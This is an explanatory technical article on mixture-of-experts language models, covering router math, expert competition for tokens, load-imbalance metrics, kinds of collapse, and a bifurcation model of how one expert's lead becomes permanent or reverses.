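# Routing competition and expert collapse in mixture-of-experts models

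## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what do its experts compete for?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of input. A small trained component, the router, picks which ones. Several of the largest language models have this design. Their input consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the router chooses experts separately for each token. Despite their name, experts have no assigned subjects. Any division of labour among them develops during training, and each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it.

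The idea dates from 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues combined a set of "local experts" with a gating network, an early form of today's router. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022), each expert in the early versions was an entire network. All the experts usually ran on every example, and the gate only set how much each answer counted. The experts already competed, because the one whose prediction fitted an example best received the largest correction from it, so small differences between experts tended to grow. But running every expert saves no computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes a layer with up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful run per input. Later designers moved this sparse layer into the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models.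 There it replaces the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after the attention mechanism has mixed in information from other tokens.

### One token's path through the layer

A token reaches the layer as a vector $x$, a list of numbers (7,168 of them in some current models) that represents the token in its context. The router holds one vector $w_i$ of the same length for each of the $N$ experts. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives expert $i$ the score $h_i = w_i \cdot x$. In the version that Fedus and colleagues describe, a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one:

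$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest shares, a set $\mathcal{T}$, and discards the rest. Each selected expert computes its output $E_i(x)$, and the layer adds the outputs together, each multiplied by its share:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The multiplier is the gate weight. Suppose a layer with four experts and $k = 2$ receives a token with vector $x = (1, 2)$.

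| Expert | Router vector | Score | Softmax share | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.61 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.22 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.14 | no |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | no |

If expert 1 outputs 2 and expert 2 outputs 1 (real outputs are long vectors), the layer's output is 0.61 × 2 + 0.22 × 1 = 1.44. The layer saves computation only because experts 3 and 4 don't run.

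Shazeer and colleagues instead discard all but the top $k$ scores before applying the softmax, so the two remaining weights become 0.73 and 0.27 and the output becomes 1.73. The order affects which router vectors this token updates during training. If the softmax covers all four experts, the scores of experts 3 and 4 are in the denominator, so the token slightly changes their router vectors even though those experts don't process it. The token changes neither experts 3 and 4 nor their router vectors if the softmax covers only the selected two.

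Some recent models drop the softmax. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the Chinese model Kimi K3, describes a router that passes each expert's score through its own sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a high score for one expert doesn't lower another's. Experts still compete when the router adds a correction to each score and keeps the top 16 of 896 experts, and again when it rescales the sigmoid scores of those 16 into gate weights.

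### Why tokens are the scarce resource

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts text better. The model predicts the next token in a batch of text, and a loss function measures how wrong the predictions were. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. For the parameters $\theta_i$ of expert $i$, the gradient is a sum over the set $B_i$ of tokens that the router sent to that expert:

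$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_{x \in B_i} g_i(x)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y(x)}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $g_i(x)$ is the gate weight. If the router sends the expert no tokens, the sum has no terms and the gradient is zero, so the prediction task doesn't update the expert, however bad its parameters are. Its parameters may still shrink a little, because many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, but that teaches the expert nothing about text. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, concludes that unpopular experts may go untrained for long periods. The gate weight also scales each token's contribution to the gradient, so, other things equal, a token with a gate weight of 0.61 moves the expert's parameters almost three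 times as far as one with 0.22.

A batch of $T$ tokens has exactly $kT$ places, and when one expert fills a place, the others cannot. Experts compete only in this sense, which does not require them to have aims.

Experts compete for tokens only within their own layer, because each sparse layer has its own router and its own experts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model has 61 layers with 384 routed experts each, or 23,424 routed experts in all. Experts in the first three layers do not compete, because a fixed hash function assigns tokens to them based on each token's identity, not a learned score. Each layer also has one shared expert, which does not compete because it processes every token.

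### Why designers accept the contest

A network with more parameters can store more, but in an ordinary ("dense") network every parameter takes part in processing every token, so size and running cost rise together. A sparse layer separates the two. Let $D$ be the number of parameters in the parts that every token uses, such as attention, $S$ the number in any shared experts, and $R$ the number in all the routed experts together. By Li's rough formula, the number $A$ active on one token is then

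$$A \approx D + S + R \cdot \frac{k}{N}$$

Adding experts while holding $k$ fixed enlarges the model and leaves the active count nearly unchanged.

To test whether the extra, mostly idle parameters help, Shazeer and colleagues trained language models with 4 to 4,096 experts of about a million parameters each. Every model used four experts and roughly the same amount of computation per word. The model with only four experts, which used all of them for every word, did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. So the gain came from having many experts to choose among, and it depends on most of them learning something.

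Current models use a much smaller share of their parameters on each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (3%) are active on any token, with 6 of the 384 routed experts selected in each layer. The smaller one has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, with 104 billion active, according to its model card. In the launch announcement, Kimi (2026), Moonshot AI's model brand, described routing and optimisation as "first-order challenges" at this degree of sparsity. Google uses the design in both closed and open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture of experts and gives the usual reason, that capacity no longer determines the cost of serving each token. Smaller models use the design too. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of dense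 and sparse models with up to 31 billion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation but not memory. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the parameters must stay loaded even though each token uses few of them. An expert that the router never picks therefore takes up expensive hardware and contributes nothing.

### Three failures that share the name "collapse"

Researchers apply the word "collapse" to three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

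Routing collapse is a state in which a few experts receive most tokens and the others almost none. Shazeer and colleagues observed that, without intervention, their gating network tended to converge on the same few experts for every input, and that the imbalance reinforced itself. Collapse can be detected by counting the tokens each expert receives.

Representation collapse concerns the tokens' vectors. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, traced it to the way corrections flow backwards through the layer. When training adjusts a token's vector, part of the adjustment passes through the router, and that part always takes the form

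$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, e_j$$

where $e_j$ is expert $j$'s router vector (written $w_j$ above) and the $c_j$ are numbers that depend on the token. The router thus pulls tokens towards combinations of the experts' routing directions. $N$ vectors can span at most $N$ dimensions, and Chi and colleagues had 32 experts in a space of 768 dimensions, so the pull was towards a small corner of the available room. Tokens that go to the same expert also drift closer to one another. The ratio is less lopsided in recent models (Kimi K3 has 896 experts and 7,168 dimensions), though the argument still applies.

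To remedy this, they computed routing scores in a separate space with few dimensions, using only each vector's direction. This reduced the crowding and raised the average score on seven multilingual benchmarks from 63.8 to 65.3. The baseline was a Switch Transformer, which already penalizes uneven load, and this suggests that an even load does not by itself keep representations apart. The two failures can still reinforce each other, and the researchers expected the crowding to be worst when one expert dominates the routing.

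The last failure is redundancy, in which experts receive different tokens but compute nearly the same thing. If all four experts in the toy layer were identical copies and each received a quarter of the places, the load would be perfectly balanced, but there would be no specialisation. The model's predictions might not reveal the problem either. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) notes that when experts give similar predictions on the inputs they share, changes in their functions and in their weights can partly cancel in the sum. A mixture can therefore fit its data well while its individual experts remain poorly determined. Token counts cannot reveal redundancy, so researchers have to compare what the experts compute.

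### Measuring an uneven load

Let $n_i$ be the number of tokens that expert $i$ receives in some stretch of data and $\bar n$ the average over the layer's experts. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their average:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{\bar n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(n_i-\bar n)^2}$$

The busiest-to-average ratio is $\max_i n_i / \bar n$. MaxVio, short for maximal violation, is that ratio minus one, so zero means perfect balance and 0.6 means the busiest expert carries 60% more than the average. The table shows all three measures for 1,000 tokens in the toy layer, where two experts per token make 2,000 places and an average load of 500.

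| Loads of the four experts | CV | Busiest-to-average | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500, 500, 500 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 800, 400, 400, 400 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 800, 800, 400, 0 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1000, 1000, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The middle rows have the same MaxVio, although one of them contains an expert that receives nothing. MaxVio is useful to engineers because experts usually sit on different chips and the whole layer waits for the busiest one. The coefficient of variation is a better guide to which experts receive too few tokens. Comparing MaxVio values across models also requires care. In complete collapse, where the same $k$ experts take every token, the busiest-to-average ratio equals $N/k$. That ratio is 2 in the toy layer, 56 in Kimi K3 and 64 in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, so a MaxVio of 1 corresponds to complete collapse in the toy layer but only a modest imbalance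 in the other two.

Any such figure depends on what data it covers and what it counts. A load can be even over a large batch but very uneven within a single document. Shazeer and colleagues also tracked "importance", the sum of an expert's gate weights over a batch, because one expert may receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones.

### Selection, fitness and groups

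Words such as "competition" and "takeover" are also used to describe evolution, where they have fairly exact meanings. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, the trait affects how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. The variant that leaves more offspring then becomes more common over the generations. Fitness is, roughly, the expected number of offspring for an individual of a given type. Only relative fitness determines which type becomes more common, so a type that leaves three offspring becomes a smaller share of the population if the other type leaves four.

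Units of selection are entities whose differences in success, passed on over time, drive evolutionary change. Organisms are the most familiar example, but genes and cells can also be units of selection, and what helps them spread may harm the body that contains them. A cancer cell divides faster than its neighbours and can kill the organism. Certain genes get into more than half of their carrier's sperm and spread even while they reduce its fertility. An expert clearly has a kind of success, its load, but it is much less clear whether it has anything like offspring.

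Selection can act within groups and between them at the same time, sometimes in opposite directions. Take two groups of 100 individuals, one with 80 cooperators and 20 free-riders, the other with 20 cooperators and 80 free-riders. Cooperators help everyone in their group at some disadvantage to themselves. In the first group, each cooperator has 5 offspring and each free-rider has 6. In the second, where there is less help, each cooperator has 2 and each free-rider has 3. The cooperators' share therefore falls from 80% to 77% in the first group and from 20% to 14% in the second. But the first group produces 520 offspring and the second only 280, so cooperators rise from 50% to 55% of the whole population. If the two groups stay separate and no new ones form, free-riders eventually take over both.

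Bodies and colonies last partly because they limit conflict among their parts. Conflict suppression is any arrangement that stops parts from gaining at the expense of the whole. Some arrangements work without monitoring. For example, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm normally gives each of a parent's two copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Other arrangements, called policing, detect or punish members that take more than their share, as when honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid.

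## Why do a few experts take over when nothing stops them?

Before training, each expert's parameters and router vector are random. No expert is good at anything yet, but they already differ. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), who put mixture-of-experts layers into image classifiers in *Robust Experts*, point out that random weights and random batches give the experts unequal scores before the first training step. Some may score too low to receive any input.

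These differences can start a feedback loop. An expert with slightly higher scores receives more tokens, so it gets more training and improves sooner than the others. Once its output is better, training raises its scores further, which brings it still more tokens. Meanwhile, an expert that received few tokens at the start remains about as random as it was. Sending tokens to it would make the model's predictions worse, at least until it had learned something, and gradient descent only takes steps that lower the loss immediately.

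Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, described this loop in a small network with two mixture layers, trained on handwritten digits and speech sounds. Under ordinary gradient descent, the experts that did best on the first few examples came to dominate the rest. Those examples raised the experts' gate weights, which brought them more training, which raised the weights again, "ad infinitum". The researchers prevented this with a temporary hard limit on each expert's accumulated weight. Their network ran every expert on every example, so a takeover does not require sparse routing. Sparse routing makes it worse, because an expert that just misses the top $k$ learns nothing from that token, whereas it would have learned a little if every expert had run.

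Shazeer and colleagues gave the same explanation for the imbalance in their sparse layer. They also noticed a benign form of the feedback, a "virtuous cycle" in which gate values diversified without an extra penalty as the experts specialised. The loop produces a division of labour if different experts lead on different tokens, but routing collapse if the same few lead on nearly all of them.

### How one token changes the scores

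The loop depends on better output leading to higher scores, yet the router never measures how good an expert is. Its vectors change only through the gradient. Take a layer that applies the softmax to the selected experts only, and let $\delta = \partial L/\partial y$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. *Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in these models, derives the effect on a selected expert's score $h_i$ from the softmax. Raising $h_i$ raises that expert's gate weight and lowers the others':

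$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial h_i} = g_j\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_i)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is one if $i$ and $j$ are the same expert and zero otherwise. Since $y = \sum_j g_j E_j$, the output changes by

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i} = g_i\,(E_i - y)$$

and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = g_i\;\delta\cdot(E_i - y).$$

The difference $E_i - y$ is the step from the layer's current output to what expert $i$ would produce alone. Its dot product with $\delta$ is, to a first approximation, the change in loss from taking that step. If moving towards expert $i$ would lower the loss, the gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the expert's score. A selected expert's score therefore rises when its output is more useful than the mixture it belongs to. The gradients for the selected experts add up to zero, so one score can rise only if another falls.

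In the earlier example layer with four experts, expert 1 outputs 2, expert 2 outputs 1, and their gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer outputs 1.73. Suppose the correct output is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, so $\delta = 1.73 - 3 = -1.27$. The gradient is −0.25 for expert 1's score and +0.25 for expert 2's, so a gradient descent step widens expert 1's lead. If the correct output had been 1, expert 2 would have gained and the lead would have shrunk. The leader extends its lead only if it is also the more useful of the selected experts. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, makes the stronger assumption that every selection raises an expert's score by a fixed amount, whether or not its output helped. Under this assumption, Kiselev finds that balance breaks down once the reinforcement is strong enough.

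The formula contains nothing about experts 3 and 4. Expert 3 might have produced exactly 3, but the layer never computed its output, so no gradient can reflect it. *Router Drift Control* adds that this holds only for one token at one layer. Other tokens can still train an unselected expert and change its router vector.

Sigmoid routers such as the one in Kimi K3 behave much the same. If $s_i$ is a selected expert's sigmoid score and the layer rescales the selected scores to sum to one, the gradient is the expression above multiplied by $1 - s_i$. That factor is positive, so it changes the gradient's size but not its sign.

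A softmax over all the experts does change the scores of experts that did not run. *VER* (2025), a paper on a vision model for robots, derives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = p_i\;\delta\cdot(m_i E_i - y)$$

where $m_i$ is one for a selected expert and zero for the rest. For an unselected expert this leaves $-p_i\,\delta\cdot y$, which depends on the layer's output and on the expert's share but not on anything the expert would have computed. If a larger version of the current output would lower the loss, the unselected scores fall, because taking share away from them strengthens the selected experts. If a larger version would raise the loss, they rise. The second case gives an excluded expert a way back, but a blind one.

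### When only one expert runs

Some layers send each token to a single expert. If the softmax covers only that expert, its gate weight is $e^{h_i}/e^{h_i} = 1$ whatever the score. The output $y$ then equals $E_i$, so the difference $E_i - y$ is zero and the router gets no gradient from the prediction task. For this reason, Shazeer and colleagues required $k$ to be greater than one so that their gate values would have useful derivatives. In such a top-1 layer, an improving expert never gains score, so the feedback loop cannot operate, but the router doesn't learn either.

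With a softmax over all the experts, the output is $y = p_1E_1$ when expert 1 wins, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = p_1(1-p_1)\;\delta\cdot E_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = -p_1p_j\;\delta\cdot E_1 \quad (j \neq 1).$$

When the winning expert is helpful ($\delta\cdot E_1 < 0$), a gradient step raises its score and lowers every other expert's score. The table gives the push on each score (the negative gradient) in the example layer when the correct output is 3.

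| Router | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2, softmax over the selected two | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 2, softmax over all four | +0.53 | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Top 1, softmax over the selected one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1, softmax over all four | +0.85 | −0.49 | −0.30 | −0.07 |

In the second row, expert 3 loses more than expert 2, even though expert 2 ran and was the less useful of the pair. In the last row, expert 1's output is compared only with no output, so expert 1 gains even if another expert would have done far better. The runner-up loses most because it has the largest remaining share. Of the four designs, this one does the least to prevent a takeover.

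The choice between the two top-1 designs also affects the size of the output, which matters if the experts were trained at full weight before joining the mixture. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) combined small add-on modules, each trained separately on its own kind of task, in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An existing method that selects one module and scales its output by its softmax share averaged 65.7 on five benchmarks. A method that applies one module at full weight averaged 72.1, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

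A router with a constant weight needs a substitute gradient. Kiselev's top-1 experiment and the one in *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) both use a "straight-through" estimate. The layer makes an all-or-nothing choice, but backpropagation computes the gradient as if the choice were a softmax.

### How a gain on one token spreads

The router doesn't store a separate score for each token. Since $h_i = w_i\cdot x$, training can change a score only by moving the vector $w_i$ along $x$ (or by changing $x$ itself, in earlier layers). With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on token $x$ therefore changes expert $i$'s score on any other token $x'$ by

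$$\Delta h_i(x') = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\,(x\cdot x').$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a softmax over the two selected experts, one training step on the example token $(1, 2)$ moves expert 1's router vector from $(0, 1)$ to about $(0.02, 1.05)$ and raises its gate weight on that token from 0.73 to 0.78. The step also changes the routing of a second token, $(2, 1)$. Before the step, expert 2 had the highest score on this token, 2, and experts 1, 3 and 4 tied for second place with a score of 1. After the step, expert 1 scores 1.10 and is selected along with expert 2, although its output on this token had not been tested.

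How far such gains spread depends on how alike the token vectors are. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, note that the vectors in a layer are not centred on zero, so their average can point in a definite direction. If most tokens share that component, an update that raises an expert's score on one of them tends to raise it on most of the others. This would help explain why a few experts can take over a whole layer rather than only the tokens they handle well. If groups of tokens had little in common with each other, the gains would stay within a group, which favours specialisation.

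The experts change in the same step. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use a simplified model in which each expert's output is a freely adjustable vector that moves at a rate proportional to its routing share. In the example, expert 1's output moves from 2 to 2.09 and expert 2's from 1 to 1.03, so the gap in quality grows along with the gap in scores. Plain gradient descent exaggerates the difference in how fast the experts change compared with AdamW, a common training algorithm. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so an expert with small gradients can still take steps of ordinary size. However, the expert still cannot learn from tokens that never reach it.

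"Ad infinitum" is also an overstatement in at least one setting. Every push contains $\delta$, so it weakens as the predictions improve. In Xu and colleagues' model, where all the experts run and have the same target, the error shrinks fast enough that no expert's share falls to zero in the long run, although it can stay very small for a long time. Their proof relies on every expert receiving some gradient, which a top-$k$ router does not provide.

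### The router and the expert accumulate the same tokens

Ahrac and colleagues found a more direct connection between an expert's training and its scores. In many current models an expert computes

$$E_i(x) = W_i^{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_i^{\text{up}}x\right)$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that damps negative numbers and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The gate matrix here is a part of the expert and is unrelated to the gate weight.) Let $u$ be any row of the gate or up matrix. The token affects that row's part of the computation only through the product $u\cdot x$, just as it affects expert $i$'s score only through $w_i\cdot x$. The chain rule therefore gives both gradients the same direction:

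$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = a(x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = b(x)\,x$$

where $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are single numbers. If the softmax covers only the selected experts, the prediction task changes $w_i$ only on tokens that expert $i$ processes. Under plain gradient descent, the router vector and the expert's input rows both end up as their starting values plus weighted sums of the same tokens.

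The weights in those sums differ and can have opposite signs, so the derivation makes alignment likely but doesn't prove it. AdamW further weakens the connection because it rescales each coordinate separately, which changes the direction of the step. Its momentum and weight decay can also move parameters that have no current gradient. But when the vectors align, a token that resembles an expert's earlier tokens gets a high score from the router and produces a strong response inside the expert.

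To test this, the researchers ran 1,000 English Wikipedia titles through three trained models: the open research model OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models), and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. At each title's last token, they recorded each selected expert's score and the lengths of the vectors $W_i^{\text{gate}}x$ and $W_i^{\text{up}}x$, which measure how strongly the expert's input side responds. Higher scores went with stronger responses in all three models.

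Comparing selected experts with unselected ones on the same tokens produced less uniform results. The table gives the average difference in response, in standard deviations, and the number of layers in which the selected experts responded more strongly.

| Model | Gate matrix | Layers | Up matrix | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | 16 of 16 | +0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3 | +0.17 | 48 of 48 | −0.01 | 13 of 48 |
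| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | 22 of 40 | +0.28 | 39 of 40 |

Only OLMoE shows the predicted difference in both matrices. Each of the other two shows it clearly in one matrix and hardly or not at all in the other.

The correlation between score and response forms early in training. In OLMoE it was already present at the first checkpoint the researchers examined, after 5,000 of more than a million training steps, and it weakened after step 20,000 without disappearing. In a model with about a billion parameters that they trained from scratch, the correlation rose early and then partly declined, but it stayed above a control in which they shuffled the pairing of router vectors and experts. The control rules out the possibility that the correlation arises only because some tokens produce high scores and strong responses with every expert.

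Ahrac and colleagues also ran a removal test on OLMoE, because a correlation doesn't show that an expert uses what the router detects. One layer at a time, they let the router choose experts as usual, kept its choices and gate weights fixed, and then removed the component along each selected expert's router vector from that expert's input. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions, one at a time. They derived these directions from the same expert's input matrices and made them perpendicular to the router vector. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router's direction increased the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did. In the other layer, layer 13, the loss fell slightly.

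Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and the router's direction was the most damaging of the 33 in only one layer, though it ranked among the top five in 14. The results are still good evidence that OLMoE's experts compute with the information the router uses to choose them. They are weaker evidence about takeovers, because none of these models had collapsed and a strong response inside an expert is not the same as a useful output. The findings do suggest that an established assignment is hard to change because a token moved to another expert goes to one whose input weights formed on different tokens.

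### How much chance decides

Starting with a balanced router does not prevent a few experts from taking over. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses two experts and a router that starts perfectly balanced. Once the experts differ in a way that matters for the task, a slight tilt in the router grows by a constant factor at each step. The router divides its scores by a temperature before the softmax, and a lower temperature makes this factor larger. In this idealised case, the tilt grows in a useful direction, related to the real boundary between the two kinds of input.

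Real routers may settle on certain experts before the differences between experts mean much. In *VER*, the experts were already trained on images and stayed fixed while a router and a large control network learned robot tasks. Across ten runs on each of two tasks, the router's favoured experts varied strongly with the random seed. In some runs the routing pattern stopped changing after 10 passes through the data on one task and about 20 on the other, even though the router added random noise to its scores. The paper attributes this to the small router learning faster than the network that uses its output. Early on, $\delta$ mostly reflects that network's random state, so the comparison $\delta\cdot(E_i - y)$ favours experts almost arbitrarily. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise found that routing "ossifies" early in training, and more so when the training data repeat.

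The router's learning alone was enough to cause the early commitment in *VER*, because the experts were fixed and could not improve. The researchers then made every expert active at first and gradually reduced the number, which allowed a direct comparison of all the experts while the control network was still learning. The final routing patterns were more similar across seeds. On one task, the average success rate rose from 77.3% to 81.3% and its spread fell from 8.3 points to 2.3, though these figures come from only three seeds.

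## When does an early lead become permanent?

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* measures how early routing settles by counting how many of 16,384 test tokens kept the same top-scoring expert from one saved checkpoint to the next. In small models with 64 experts per layer, the share was about 2% at the first checkpoint, roughly what chance would give, then 60% at the next, a tenth of the way through training, and over 95% at the end. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes the open model of that name, reports that up to about 60% of the router's choices matched those of the finished model after only 1% of training. Chance would give 12.5%, since the router picks 8 of 64 experts.

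Token assignments can settle without one expert taking over, because each expert may keep a fixed set of tokens of roughly equal size. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, repeating the training data made routing more stable without predictably changing how evenly the load was spread. Whether an uneven load also becomes permanent depends on how much being selected raises an expert's score and on what counteracts that increase.

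### A threshold for two experts

Kiselev reduces the problem to two experts with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. At each step the router picks one at random, with softmax probabilities $p_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i/T}$. The temperature $T$ sets how much a gap in scores matters: the higher it is, the closer the choice comes to a coin toss. Each score then changes by

$$\eta\,\big(a\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ selected}] - \gamma r_i + b_i\big).$$

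Here $a$ is the reinforcement an expert gets for being selected, $\gamma$ is the rate at which scores decay towards zero, $b_i$ is a constant push for or against expert $i$ that comes from the data or the design, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Over many small steps the random choices average out, and each score changes at the rate $ap_i - \gamma r_i + b_i$. Let $y = r_1 - r_2$ be the gap between the scores and $h = b_1 - b_2$ the net bias towards expert 1. For two experts, the softmax gives exactly $p_1 - p_2 = \tanh(y/2T)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting one score's equation from the other's leaves

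$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h.$$

The tanh term widens the gap, because the expert with the higher score wins more selections. The decay term $-\gamma y$ closes it.

Without a bias, equal sharing ($y = 0$) is always a resting point, but it may not be a stable one. Near zero, $\tanh(y/2T)$ is approximately $y/2T$, so

$$\frac{dy}{dt} \approx \left(\frac{a}{2T} - \gamma\right)y.$$

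If $a < 2\gamma T$, a lead of any size fades, because $\tanh(x) < x$ for positive $x$. If $a > 2\gamma T$, an expert that gets ahead by chance keeps its lead. Even the smallest lead grows until decay balances reinforcement, and its final size doesn't depend on how it began.

With $a = 3$ and $\gamma = T = 1$, reinforcement is above the threshold of 2. The gap stops growing at about 2.58, where $3\tanh(y/2) = y$, which gives shares of 93% and 7%.

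Kiselev checked the threshold by simulating the random version of the rule with batches of tokens. Imbalance became visible only at temperatures somewhat lower than the formula predicts, because just below the threshold a lead grows too slowly to show up before the run ends. A load that looks even after a short experiment may therefore still be becoming uneven.

### Reversing a takeover

Suppose expert 1 has its 93% and a steady bias now favours expert 2, perhaps because the data have changed. The leader's share falls a little, but its remaining selections still support its score. The takeover ends only when the leader's resting point disappears, which happens when the slope of the right-hand side reaches zero there:

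$$\frac{a}{2T}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\frac{y}{2T} = \gamma.$$

In the example this occurs at $y \approx 1.32$, where the equation gives $h \approx -0.415$. A weaker bias against the leader never reverses the lead, however long the bias lasts. The table shows expert 1's share as the bias slowly increases and then slowly disappears.

| Bias against expert 1 | Share while the bias grows | Share while the bias shrinks again |
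|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 82% | 4% |
| 0.42 | 4% | 4% |

At most levels of bias the share has two possible values, and which one holds depends on the system's history, a property called hysteresis. Removing the bias does not restore expert 1, which would need a bias of more than 0.415 in its own favour. Kiselev's batch simulations produced the same kind of hysteresis loop, which grew wider with stronger reinforcement, as the equation predicts.

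Negative feedback on load can remove the loop. If $\ell_i$ is the share of the current batch that goes to expert $i$, Kiselev adds $-\rho(\ell_i - \tfrac12)$ to the change in its score, so an expert with more than half the load loses score in proportion to the excess. This replaces $a$ with $a - \rho$ in the equation for the gap. Lasting leads disappear once $a - \rho \le 2\gamma T$, which means $\rho \ge 1$ in the example. A weaker correction leaves the load far from even but makes a takeover much easier to reverse. With $\rho = 0.5$, the leader still settles at 86%, but the bias needed to dislodge it drops from 0.415 to 0.156.

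Raising the temperature or the decay rate also moves the system towards balance, and it may not be possible to tell from load data which change is responsible. In *Congestion or Temperature?*, Mouzouni (2026) analysed a model that penalises the use of an expert more as its load rises. Near an even load, this penalty has almost the same effect as a higher softmax temperature, and fits to 14 OLMoE checkpoints could not separate the two. Mouzouni also withdrew an earlier finding, cited by Kiselev, that the pressure towards balance rose and then relaxed during training. That pattern came from a flaw in the estimation method, so it is not evidence of how leads form or fade.

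### More than two experts

With $N$ experts and no bias, Kiselev finds that equal sharing becomes unstable at

$$a = N\gamma T.$$

At equal shares, raising one expert's score by a small amount $v$ at the others' expense raises its probability by $v/(NT)$. This adds $av/(NT)$ to its reinforcement and $\gamma v$ to its decay. The threshold rises with $N$ because each expert is selected only $1/N$ of the time, which weakens the feedback.

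The condition describes only small departures from equality, so a large layer that meets it can still collapse. Kiselev warns that the condition does not replace a full analysis of many experts. For example, with 64 experts, $a = 8$ and $\gamma = T = 1$, equal sharing is stable because 8 is far below 64. But the same equations have another stable state, in which one expert receives about 97% of the selections and the other 63 split the rest. If the others start with equal shares, one expert's share climbs to 97% when it starts above roughly 55%, and its lead fades when it starts below that.

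With two experts, a lead of any size becomes permanent above the threshold and disappears below it. With many experts, small leads disappear and large ones become permanent under a wide range of conditions, so a router that corrects small imbalances by itself may still fail to recover from a large one.

### When selection never reaches an expert

Kiselev's equation gives each expert one score for all tokens, so it cannot distinguish an expert that wins most tokens from one that wins only those it handles best. It also rewards every selection equally, even when the expert's output was poor. Nobody has measured $a$ and $\gamma$ in a large language model, so the threshold cannot be used to predict whether a particular model will collapse. The threshold does show that feedback and decay are enough to produce permanent leads, even when the experts are equally good.

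The model overstates how easily a losing expert can recover under top-$k$ routing. Because the model's router chooses at random, the losing expert in the example still gets 7% of the selections, and a strong enough bias can revive it. Under top-$k$ routing, an expert that never ranks in the top $k$ gets no selections, and a small change in its score doesn't change that.

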